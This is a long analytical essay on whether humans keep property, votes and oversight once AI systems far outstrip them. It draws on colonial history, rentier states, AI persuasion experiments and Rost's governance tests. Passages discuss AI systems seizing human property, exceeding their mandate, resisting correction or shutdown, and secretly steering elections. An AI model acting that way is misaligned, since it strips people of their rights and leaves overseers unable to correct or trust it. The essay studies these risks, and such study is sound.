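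The British settled Tasmania in 1803. The University of Tasmania's *Telling Places in Country* gives 4,000 as a conservative estimate of the Aboriginal population before the conflict. The settlers wanted grazing land, and by 1830 they had 680,000 sheep on what had largely been hunting grounds. British law formally protected Aboriginal people. When Governor George Arthur arrived in 1824, he threatened to prosecute anyone who murdered them, but the colony only ever prosecuted one colonist for killing an Aboriginal person. The colony hanged two Aboriginal men in 1826 for killing colonists. In 1828 Arthur declared martial law in the settled districts.

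The historian Nicholas Clements estimates that colonists killed more than 600 of the roughly 1,000 Aboriginal people in the war zone of Tasmania's Black War, according to the University of Newcastle's *Noted works* (2014). Disease and hunger killed many others. *The Black War* (2012), a chapter in a Cambridge history of Tasmania, estimates that the Aboriginal population fell by at least 90% in just over 30 years. The government exiled most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where only 47 were still alive in 1847. Their descendants and those of other Aboriginal Tasmanians live in Tasmania today.

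Aboriginal Tasmanians had the means to fight back in the Black War. Colonists died at half the rate of Australians in the First World War, but at a much higher rate than Australians in the Second. Clements began his research assuming that Aboriginal people had been relatively helpless and that the killing was genocide, but he told The Examiner, for *Black War horrors finally told*, that he had changed his mind about both. Other historians still call it genocide. The resistance did not win the Aboriginal people an acceptable settlement. It frightened the colonists, many of whom came to believe that they would be safe only if Aboriginal people were removed or exterminated.

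The colonization of Tasmania is one of the closest precedents for what pessimists fear from AI with aims of its own. Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, thinks far stronger AI systems would respect human property because they would fear losing their own. When Daniel Filan pressed him on history in a 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi replied that even conquerors with much better technology seldom take everything. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, for example, and Indian princes kept lands and titles under the British. The Mongols reportedly planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, pointed out that they could tax the population instead.

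Assadi accepts that Tasmania comes closest to the kind of conquest the pessimists' argument needs. But he thinks it differs from the AI case because the capability gap was enormous from the start, and because the colonists and the Aboriginal people had never shared a system of property. Clements, in *Tasmania's Black War* (2017), likewise describes the two sides as the most technologically dissimilar people ever to meet. Filan objected that the gap between AI and people would presumably become that large at some point. Assadi answered that people and AI systems would by then have shared a property system for a long time, so his argument depends mainly on whether sharing a property system protects the weaker side.

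The Cherokee are a better test of that than the Tasmanians. With encouragement from Thomas Jefferson's government, they had taken up American-style farming and government. They had treaties with the United States, and in 1832 the Supreme Court sided with them against Georgia. The army drove most of them west in 1838 anyway, and thousands died. Assadi told Filan that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because tribes further west learned they could not trust the United States. He blamed Andrew Jackson's racism and said the pessimists' argument is about what rational AI systems would do.

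That is a fair point about the pessimists' argument, but it does little to help the people who lose their land. It is also unclear that the taking was irrational. The United States went on to acquire most of the continent, so any loss of trust was not enough to stop it. Filan also worried that one seizure makes the next more likely. If each of many AI systems had even a 0.5% chance of taking human property, one of them might start a chain reaction. Assadi called this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AI systems might police one another.

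His examples of mild conquest also have an explanation that he does not spell out. The Spanish, the British in India and the Mongols in China ruled large farming populations whose taxes and labour they wanted, and local nobles helped them collect. In Tasmania the colonists mainly wanted the land. People whose work had lost its value to AI systems, but who still occupied land and used energy, would in that respect be more like the Aboriginal Tasmanians. Unlike the Tasmanians, they would own shares, houses and bank deposits under laws that the AI systems might also depend on for their own dealings. The Cherokee had begun to gain a similar position, but it was never as closely tied to the stronger side's wealth.

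### What protected the groups that did well

Votes, economic usefulness, relatives among the strong and outside patrons could each have protected a weak group.

| Group | Vote | Economic usefulness | Relatives among the strong | Outside patrons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioners in rich democracies | Yes | Low | Yes | Few, and little need of them | Mostly good |
| Children in rich democracies | No | Low now, high later | Yes | Schools, courts, charities | Mostly good, often bad without parents |
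| Black citizens of the US South, 1898–1965 | In law, rarely in practice | High | Few whom the strong acknowledged | Federal government, largely absent for decades | Poor schools, little political voice |
| Native American trust beneficiaries | Yes, but a small minority | Their land was valuable | Few | Courts; Congress both helped and obstructed | Missing records, partial compensation |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | No | Low, but their land was valuable | Few | Some officials, to little effect | Population fell by at least 90% |
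| Enslaved people in the British Empire | No | Very high | Some, but owners seldom acknowledged them | Abolitionists | Freedom in the 1830s, no compensation |
| Farmed animals | No | Very high | None | Welfare groups, some voters | Mostly short, confined lives |

Groups without bargaining power have been treated best when they had relatives among the powerful, but kinship alone did not guarantee good treatment. Many slave owners fathered children with women they enslaved, and colonial law made those children slaves because their mothers were. Good treatment seems to depend on whether powerful people regard the weak as their own, and even then the protection can fail. The Nazi government gassed about 70,000 disabled people in 1940 and 1941. Hitler stopped the gassing programme after families and clergy protested, but doctors continued killing patients by starvation and drugs until the end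 of the war.

Votes help, as the evidence from Southern schools suggests, but they are secure only while stronger parties are willing to count them. Children can do without votes because their parents can vote. Patrons have achieved a great deal for some groups, but usually late and on terms that suited the patrons or the people they had to buy off. Louisiana's Black citizens waited more than 60 years for the federal government to restore their vote.

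The gap in ability between two groups predicts very little about how one treats the other. Black Southerners and Native Americans were as able as the people who cheated them, while babies are less able than almost anyone and are usually treated well. Pessimists about AI therefore can't infer bad treatment from a wide gap, nor can optimists cite weak people who do well as evidence that institutions protect the weak in general.

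Several explanations fit the pattern equally well. Pensioners and children have relatives among the strong, but everyone has also been a child and expects to grow old, so affection and self-interest both favour them. White people saw all the human groups that fared badly as belonging to another race, so racism could explain both the bad treatment and the lack of acknowledged relatives. In Louisiana, the loss of the vote followed years of violence and a long retreat by the federal government, and it is hard to say how much each of these contributed to what came after.

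Seven cases are also very few, and they are famous partly because they are extreme. Prisoners, refugees and medieval serfs might suggest a different pattern. The findings also depend heavily on when one judges the outcome. A historian would have found little hope for enslaved people in the Caribbean in 1780, or for Black voters in Louisiana in 1910. Both groups later gained a great deal, though most of the people alive at those dates died before then.

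In every case, the more powerful group was also human. Abolitionists could imagine being enslaved themselves, and voters who raise pensions expect to collect them one day. These cases are therefore a better guide to AI that serves a few human owners than to AI with aims of its own.

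## Voting when governments depend less on citizens

Louisiana's Democrats took the vote from most Black citizens because they expected to suffer little for it. A modern government that cancelled an election would usually suffer far more, because it would still need people to pay taxes, go to work and, in some countries, serve in the army, and many of them might refuse. Pessimists about AI think that voting gets much of its power from this need, and that AI could remove the need while elections continue.

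### What governments need from citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that nothing makes states serve their citizens automatically. Citizens influence the state deliberately, by voting and protesting, but also without trying, because it needs workers for its economy and offices, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has reasons to build schools and extend rights. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook such influences because they have never seen a society without them.

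AI could remove governments' dependence on citizens piece by piece. If AI systems do most of the work, most tax revenue comes from their profits, and a government loses little when its citizens are badly educated. If AI systems also do the policing and fighting, the government no longer has to worry about what soldiers and police think of their orders. It might also be able to predict protests and stop them before they grow. And if AI systems draft and interpret the laws, the laws may become so complicated that people need AI to find out what their rights are.

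This could happen without anyone planning it. States compete, so a government that insists on human soldiers and officials may fall behind one that doesn't. AI administrators might be cheaper than human ones, and rulers would like officials who never take bribes or build a following of their own.

Elections could continue, and public services might well improve. But politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. The boards that check these decisions would need AI systems too. Kulveit and colleagues think citizens could still vote regularly but have little effect on what the state does. The state would also lose less by cutting back citizens' rights.

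One objection to the obvious remedy, taxing AI and sharing out the money, is that it would only move the problem, since citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them. Pensioners already live on money from the state, but they vote alongside millions of workers whom the state can't do without. If AI did those workers' jobs, the workers would be in the same position as the pensioners.

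A vote can lose its force without any change in the law. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, and its citizens could cut that by 60 if they stopped working and paying taxes. They vote for higher pensions, which would cost the ruling group 20. Ignoring the result would save the group 20 but risk losing 60, so it honors the vote. Now suppose AI does nearly all the work, and the same strike would cut output by only 5. Ignoring the result would still save 20 but risk only 5, so the group has much less reason to honor the vote.

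The example leaves out at least three things. Strikes are hard to organise, so rulers may expect to lose much less than 60 even today. AI might also make the economy much larger. If output rose to 1,000 and citizens could still disrupt 5% of it, they could threaten 50, nearly as much as before but a far smaller share of output. And rulers who ignore an election may suffer other losses, such as a split in their own party or trouble with the courts. If those losses came to 25, rulers would lose 30 in all by ignoring the vote, and would still do better to respect it. Optimists and pessimists about democracy mostly disagree about how large these other losses are and whether AI would shrink them too.

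Another assumption in the example is that the AI systems work for the ruling group. If they served everyone, citizens could withhold the systems' work along with their own, and might have more leverage than they do now. If the systems had aims of their own, they would have most of the leverage, and the ruling group's orders might soon have as little effect as the pensioner's vote.

### Why rulers extended the vote

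The argument assumes that, historically, people got political rights because they could cause trouble or because the state needed them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000), the best-known formal version of this view, argues that nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them because the elites feared revolution. A promise of higher spending was not enough to prevent one, since the elites could break it once the danger had passed. Giving people the vote made the promise believable because it let them set future taxes themselves.

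In an example of the model with invented numbers, four-fifths of the people are poor and earn 25 each, while the rich earn 400, so the average income is 100. If the poor had the vote, they would set a tax of 50%, the highest rate at which the rich would not move their wealth into untaxed activity. They would share the proceeds equally, leaving each poor person with 62.5. A revolution would destroy 60% of the economy and leave each poor person with 50. The poor would therefore prefer a revolution to staying at 25, but would prefer the vote to both.

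The rich could also keep power and pay the poor 62.5 in any year when they threatened revolution. Suppose that happens one year in five, and people value next year's income at 90% of this year's. The payments are then worth only 35.5 a year to the poor, who would revolt unless they got the vote. If the poor threatened revolution four years in five, the payments would be worth about 56 a year, and the rich could keep the vote to themselves. Workers who can threaten revolt more often are therefore less likely to get the vote, because they can trust the payments to continue. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

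In the same model, a ruling group with AI soldiers would have no reason to share power. If a revolution would leave the poor with only a tenth of the economy, each poor person would get 12.5, half of what they already earn. The poor would therefore not revolt, and the rich could safely offer them nothing.

Acemoglu and Robinson's argument shows why people without leverage would struggle to gain the vote, but not that people who already have it would lose it, because it assumes that nobody can take the vote back. They argue that excluding people is difficult once political parties have formed, though they accept that coups happen. Yet their own history includes the case of France, which introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848 and then took the vote from 2.8 million men through new restrictions in 1850. Louisiana also took the vote from existing voters after 1898.

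The model also implies that people who have leverage now but expect to lose it because of AI should distrust promises of future generosity and insist on something the powerful can't easily reverse. For the nineteenth-century poor, that was the vote. Today's citizens already have it, and it isn't obvious what would be harder to reverse.

Reasonable evidence supports the theory that fear of revolution helped persuade governments to extend the vote. When Earl Grey introduced Britain's reform bill in 1831, he said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2011) tested the theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938. They used revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened each government would have felt, and found strong support for the theory.

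Acemoglu and Robinson accept that causes other than fear contributed, especially to votes for women. These included changing values, competition between elite factions and pressure from the middle class. Women in New Zealand, for example, won the vote in 1893 by petitioning, when nobody expected them to revolt.

A different explanation is that governments extended the vote in return for military service. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, examined countries since 1817 that did not yet allow all men to vote. Their data covered 1,371 country-years, during which countries extended the vote to men of more social classes 47 times. They estimated the chance of such an extension in a given year at about 1.5% without conscription, whether or not the country was at war. With conscription, the estimates were 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime.

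Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and wider democratisation, even just after wars. If governments had extended the vote to placate armed and angry conscripts, the threat should have been greatest when the soldiers came home, and it should have led to other democratic reforms as well. The study also found no evidence that conscription made governments more likely to extend the vote to women alone, which fits the idea that the vote was a reward for men who fought. However, the study covers only 47 extensions of the vote, and wars change much else in a country.

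Whether German conscripts gained representation depends on whether one counts the right to vote or influence over government. Ingesson and colleagues cite Germany as a success for conscripts, because all German men over 25 could vote from 1871. Acemoglu and Robinson call it an oligarchy. Landlords controlled how people voted in the countryside, and parliament could not appoint ministers. German men could vote but had much less influence over government, which is roughly what pessimists expect for everyone under advanced AI.

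Mass armies have since become less common, so we can partly test whether citizens keep the vote when governments no longer need them as soldiers. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage argue in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) that railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century, and that precise long-range weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and Germany suspended its own in 2011, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer drafted. Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies without conscription were no more likely to collapse or suffer coups than democracies with it. This is encouraging, although these governments still needed the same men to work and pay taxes.

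### What oil money does to governments

Governments that get much of their income from oil depend less on taxpayers. Political scientists call them rentier states, because this income is rent from a resource. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even outside the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations. Oil-rich governments can keep taxes low and spend freely, so people demand less from them. They can also afford more police and soldiers. Finally, their economies may grow without the education and specialised jobs that help people organise.

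Oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways, so oil may not be what makes them authoritarian. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, criticised earlier studies for covering short periods and ignoring lasting differences between countries. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before it sold any oil and might still be one if it had never found any. Haber and Menaldo compared each country with itself as its oil and mineral income changed, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no sign that this income made countries less democratic. According to a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, many versions of their analysis even suggested a "resource blessing".

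Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's effect may have changed over two centuries. Foreign companies took much of the profit until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil. Andersen and Ross argued that after nationalisation, oil did make authoritarian countries less likely to become democratic. If they are right, the damage comes from money that reaches the government without passing through its citizens, which is the part of the comparison that matters most for AI. The dispute is not settled, and I put only moderate weight on either side's statistics.

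Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and is still among the world's most democratic countries. It saved much of the oil money in a public fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen. But it had already been a stable democracy with capable officials for decades, and most government revenue still comes from other sources. Venezuela was also an elected democracy when oil prices soared in the 1970s. In 2024 its government declared that President Nicolás Maduro had won re-election, although the opposition published tally sheets from most polling stations showing that he had lost heavily. Venezuela's democracy had survived on oil money for decades before it declined, and oil was only one of many causes of the country's decline.

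Authoritarian oil states also treat their people very differently from one another. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person per year between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on the wider population when they fear an uprising, and Oman's sultan had come to power during one. So Omanis probably did well because they still had leverage, even though the state didn't need their taxes.

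Some writers on AI draw on such cases to predict an "intelligence curse". They expect AI to resemble oil because it takes enormous investment, a few companies and states are likely to control it, and it brings in money without needing many people. Governments now pay for schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, so in an automated economy they would have less reason to hire human teachers, even though parents might still want them. The writers expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, since oil runs out and oil states still need human soldiers and officials. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied about 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

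Critics object to comparing AI with oil. Companies can build rival AI systems by hiring engineers, whereas countries can't create oilfields that way, so competition could push AI prices down until most of the gains went to customers. This is a good objection to the claim that a few AI companies will grow rich on economic rent. It is a weaker response to the worry about governments, which could tax a competitive AI industry and still have little need for people's work.

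Even the richest oil states depend on human soldiers and human workers, many of them foreigners without a vote, so they can't show what would happen if a government needed nothing from its people. If oil does weaken democracy, AI could plausibly weaken it more. Pessimists would lose their best modern precedent if oil turned out not to weaken democracy, but they could still be right that citizens lose leverage when governments depend less on them.

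### Whether habit and coordination could be enough

Established democracies may survive because everybody expects them to. Barry Weingast makes a version of this argument in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). Rulers can often get away with abusing one group if they keep the support of another. Citizens can stop them by agreeing in advance on what counts as an abuse and opposing it together, whoever the victim is. A constitution helps by defining abuses they can all recognize. If a president cancels an election, everybody can see the violation and knows that others are likely to resist.

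Rich democracies have been very durable. Przeworski and Limongi reported in *Modernization* (1997) that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. But rich democracies also need large numbers of skilled people who can refuse to cooperate, so both theories would predict their survival. The more useful cases are countries that lost one kind of dependence on citizens and stayed democratic, as Norway did when it found oil and the United States did when it ended the draft. They suggest that habit and coordination can make up for some of the leverage citizens lose, but citizens have not yet lost nearly all their leverage in any country.

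President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law late one evening in December 2024. Crowds gathered at parliament, and its members, some of whom climbed the fence to get in, voted to overturn the decree within about three hours. Yoon withdrew it before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. The episode fits Weingast's theory well, because people recognised the abuse immediately and acted together. It also helped that soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, whereas machines might have cleared the building before the vote.

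Coordination works best against sudden and obvious abuses. It would probably work less well against the changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which ministers follow AI advice a little more each year and officials leave without being replaced. No single step would seem to justify a general strike, and by the time people agreed that they had lost control, a strike might no longer disrupt anything.

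A right can also last for centuries after its holder has lost the power to use it. Every British law still needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. The royal family has prospered under this arrangement. If voters lost their power in the same way, a pensioner might keep her income and her vote for the rest of her life, while election results were decided elsewhere and nobody openly said so. This would be much better than poverty, but she would depend entirely on other people's goodwill.

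### AI that wins arguments

Voters could also lose influence even if governments did exactly what voters asked for, if AI systems had determined those requests. Comparing policy with public opinion would not reveal this loss, because the two would still match.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of AI persuasion so far, with four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, British participants rated how much they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that argued for the policy, without being told which it was, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

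| Who did the persuading | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat | How much further AI shifted it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance, and AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

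AI lost all of its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. It normally sent 294 words at once, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Without these limits, the AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when restricted. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no connection with whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

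AI beat the experts because it had more to say and could say it faster, not because it had a special talent for manipulation. That is less sinister, but it does not favor whoever is right. At least in a 14-minute chat, people could not reliably judge what they were told, so in this respect the gap was close to radical.

In the fourth experiment, AI or professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. AI can therefore change what people do as well as what they say, at least when little is at stake.

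Most of the effect did not last. The researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The earlier conversations about Save the Children no longer had a detectable effect on donations.

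These results are weak evidence of how many votes AI could move in a real election. The participants were paid volunteers who heard only one side in each conversation. Voters hear from rival campaigns and from people they know, and few would give a campaign 14 minutes. If one voter in 20 did, and the effects were the same as in the experiments, average opinion on the policy discussed would move by about 0.6 points immediately and by 0.1 points some months later. Those figures measure agreement with a policy, but people often vote for a party while disagreeing with some of its policies.

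The estimate could be too low if people talk to AI systems every day. Someone who asks the same assistant about the news, her pension and her doctor's advice might hear its political views hundreds of times a year, and might trust it more than she trusts a stranger. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations build up.

Who controls the AI systems matters at least as much as how persuasive they are. If rival parties had equally good AI, their efforts might largely cancel out, and small campaigns could afford advocates as good as those of large ones. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AI could still favor one side by deciding which positions their systems will argue for. A system with its own aims could do the same secretly.

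### Votes for AI systems

If rulers give votes to those whose work or cooperation they need, AI systems might eventually get them too. No country lets AI systems vote today, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. But some places already give votes to organisations, which makes AI voting a less remote idea. In the City of London, businesses appoint voters according to how many people work for them. In Newark, Delaware, companies that owned property could vote in local referendums, and in 2018 one man who managed several companies cast 31 votes. The city later changed its rules.

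AI systems could do this on a much larger scale. Suppose a country with 50 million voters gives each copy of an AI system a vote, and running one copy long enough to vote costs $10. Anyone with $510 million could run 51 million copies and outvote all the human voters. "One person, one vote" works partly because nobody can produce a new adult in less than 18 years, and because parents have very little control over how their adult children vote.

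Other ways of counting AI votes have problems too. If each model had one vote however many copies it had, a developer could make millions of slightly different models. If each owner could cast one vote for all of their AI systems, owners would get a second vote. If a legislature capped AI votes at 10% of the total, a candidate with the support of every AI system would need only about 44.5% of the human vote to win. An 18-year waiting period would only delay these problems.

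The best argument for giving AI systems votes anyway is that some of them may come to have interests. Many democratic theorists hold that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and laws could affect AI systems profoundly by allowing their owners to alter, copy or delete them. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there was a realistic possibility of conscious or strongly agentic AI systems in the near future. If such systems existed, a society that gave them no say would dominate them, however kindly it treated them. It would be unwise to rely too heavily on our sense that giving them votes is ridiculous, because men were once confident that women were unfit to vote.

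Having interests does not by itself give anyone a right to vote. Pigs and tourists have interests, and so do children, whose interests adults are supposed to look after until the children can vote for themselves. AI systems could likewise have legal protection against cruelty, or human guardians who could sue on their behalf. But these arrangements worked badly for many of the people who had to rely on them in the past, and AI systems, unlike children, might have to rely on them permanently.

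It also matters whose wishes an AI system's vote would express. If the system did whatever its owner wanted, its vote would in effect be the owner's. If it faithfully served an ordinary citizen, she would have two votes, which would be harmless only if everyone else had two as well. The vote would be the system's own only if it had aims of its own. Such a system would have the strongest claim to a vote, but giving it one would also be the most dangerous for people.

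If AI systems had genuine interests, it would also be harder to justify stopping them from outnumbering human voters. If one system deserved a vote because it could suffer, its copies would presumably deserve votes for the same reason, even if somebody had made them to win an election. A country that wanted to treat such systems fairly without handing them control would have to limit copying before it gave them the vote, and the systems could then vote to remove the limit.

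## Representatives who are far more capable than the people they represent

AI systems could have far more influence by running parts of a government than by voting in elections. Ministers who now rely on officials for advice might come to rely on AI systems, and legislatures might later let those systems set interest rates or plan hospitals. Even if the systems tried only to serve the people they act for, those people would still need a way to notice mistakes and get them corrected, and a reason to believe that the systems meant well.

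### Agents who know more than their principals

Economists call her difficulty a principal-agent problem. An agent usually has hidden information, which he knows and the principal doesn't, such as which investment funds pay him a commission. Much of what he does is also hidden action, because the principal can't see whether he studied the market before investing. Principals mostly protect themselves by monitoring their agents and dismissing those who do badly.

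Dismissal is a weak threat if the person being represented rarely spots bad work. Suppose a financial adviser would earn £2,000 by putting a pensioner's savings into a poor fund, and would lose £10,000 in future fees if she found out and left. Cheating her pays only if her chance of finding out is below one in five. If the fund is so complicated that her chance is one in 100, the threat would deter him only if he stood to lose more than £200,000. Governments can threaten human advisers with losses that large, such as losing their licences or going to prison. It is unclear what would have the same effect on an AI system, or whether losing its position would deter it at all.

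She could also judge the agent by results, but this is slow. Suppose a careful fund manager loses money in 30% of years and a careless one in 40%, and she thinks hers is equally likely to be either. If he loses money in four of ten years, she should raise her probability that he is careless only from 50% to 56%. To learn more, she would have to examine how he makes decisions or ask someone who understands them.

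A well-meaning agent can still misunderstand what people want, even if it doesn't need threats. A health system might assume that pensioners want to live as long as possible and cut home visits to pay for cancer drugs, when many of them might prefer the visits. Monitoring would let the pensioners discover the misunderstanding while they could still correct it. It would also give them evidence about the system's intentions, which are hidden information too.

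### How voters control central banks

Few voters or members of parliament could set interest rates. Many countries leave the job to central banks, partly because politicians are tempted to cut rates before an election and let inflation rise after it. The officials who run these banks know much more about monetary policy than the people they work for.

The British government sets a public inflation target for the Bank of England, currently 2% a year. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor must write an open letter explaining why and what the Bank will do about it. The Bank publishes minutes of its decisions on interest rates, and its officials testify before parliamentary committees. The government chooses a new governor when the old one's term ends, and Parliament can change the Bank's powers by law.

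These arrangements had a hard test in 2022, when British inflation reached 11.1%. Anyone who bought food could tell that the Bank had missed its target. It was much harder to tell how much the Bank was to blame, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up the price of gas. Economists outside the Bank argued about it, members of parliament questioned the governor, Andrew Bailey, and the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke found serious shortcomings, including outdated software. Bailey kept his job, so the public's control was not strict, but experts able to judge the Bank's work had examined it and published their findings.

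Politicians can also redirect a central bank without understanding its methods. New Zealand's parliament told its central bank in 2018 to pursue high employment as well as stable prices, and a new government removed the employment goal in 2023. Each parliament needed to know only what it wanted from the bank, and could know less about economics than the bank's staff.

Central banks are comparatively easy to oversee, because anyone can compare the official inflation figure with prices in the shops, and many economists outside the bank can judge its decisions. If an AI system ran monetary policy, people could still see the inflation figure, but outside economists might no longer be able to tell whether the system had made a mistake.

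### Rost's six tests

Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) that theories of good government have always assumed that rulers and ruled can roughly understand each other. He takes six tests from political theory and AI safety research, tries each on an existing institution, and then applies all six to an imagined AI system far more capable than any human or human institution.

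Rost gives this system favourable conditions. It has authority over one limited field, such as monitoring catastrophic risks or checking that countries comply with their treaties, while governments keep all their other powers. People can legally suspend or replace it, and they must renew its mandate at regular intervals. It also tries to do the job they gave it.

| Test | What it asks | Existing case | Result for the imagined AI system |
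|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Risk scores in criminal sentencing | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can others see what it does, demand explanations and impose penalties? | Central banks | In doubt; depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | In doubt; depends on technical progress |
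| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its power? | The European Commission | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails; better design might help |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better design might help |

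The legitimacy test draws on John Rawls, who held that political power must rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Rost distinguishes between opacity, where people lack the tools or permission to see an AI system's reasoning, and incomprehensibility, where they could see all of it and still not follow it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court dealt with opacity in 2016, when it let judges consult a commercial program that predicted reoffending. Because the developer kept the method secret, the court required warnings about the program's limits and did not let the program determine sentences. Researchers may fix opacity with better tools, but Rost thinks no institutional reform would fix incomprehensibility.

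Subsidiarity is the principle that the lowest level of government able to handle a matter should handle it. An AI system that does almost everything better would always have a case for taking on more. Legislatures might give it new tasks after it succeeds at earlier ones. It might exceed its mandate in an emergency, and people might approve afterwards because the action worked. Or its field might have no clear boundary. Preventing pandemics, for example, also involves farming, travel and housing.

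Existing institutions expand in similar ways. Between 2009 and 2021, the Bank of England created money to buy £895 billion of bonds, in a programme that began as a response to the financial crisis. The government permitted this, but few people in 2008 would have considered it part of the Bank's ordinary work. The European Union's rules against such expansion are fairly weak. If national parliaments holding a third of the votes object that a proposed law is not a matter for the EU, the Commission must reconsider it but can still go ahead. Twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on strikes in 2012, and the Commission withdrew it but said this was because the proposal lacked political support.

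Rost judges that his imagined system would not be resilient, because government would depend on a single system and have no substitute if it broke down. He is less sure whether it would be corrigible, meaning that it would accept correction. In an emergency, Rome could appoint a dictator for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, won his war in 16 days and resigned. He had to live among people who expected him to resign and could make him suffer if he didn't. A far more capable AI system might have no such reason to accept correction. It would have to want to accept it, or face technical limits that it couldn't get around however intelligent it was, and nobody has yet built such limits. Rost doesn't rule out that it might accept correction because it saw the value of people's trust.

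His most original claim is that several of these checks would fail together. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to parliament, and a government can replace a governor whose explanations it finds unconvincing. So a weakness in one check need not weaken the others. But citizens who assess reasons, committees that demand explanations and courts that hear challenges must all be able to evaluate what the institution did. If none of them can evaluate what an AI system did, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all weaken at once.

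Extra checks provide much less protection when they all fail on the same cases. Suppose a parliament, a court and a newspaper each miss one abuse in ten. If their failures are unrelated, only one abuse in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same abuses because none of them can understand those cases, one in ten gets past. The second and third checks then add no protection, and neither would a fourth of the same kind.

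One objection is that Rost guaranteed his result by judging a superhuman system with tests made for human democracies. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on his tests, whereas they would all fail rigged ones. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Rost counts a gap as radical once overseers can no longer judge the system well enough to keep the usual checks working, so the checks fail almost by definition when the gap is radical.

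His argument leaves open which decisions would involve such a gap. People might be able to tell whether one AI system delivers pensions on time but not whether another is preventing wars. Rost suggests limiting AI authority to fields where people can assess the outcomes. That would exclude AI from many of the problems where people would have the strongest reason to want its help.

### Track records, expert rule and kind masters

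Perhaps people don't need to understand an AI system's reasoning if they can see that its decisions turn out well. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known defence of this kind of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by deciding for themselves. A pensioner has reason to keep her blood pressure down, and she will probably manage it better by taking the dose her doctor prescribes than by working one out herself. She can do this without understanding the drug, but she needs some evidence that the doctor's advice works.

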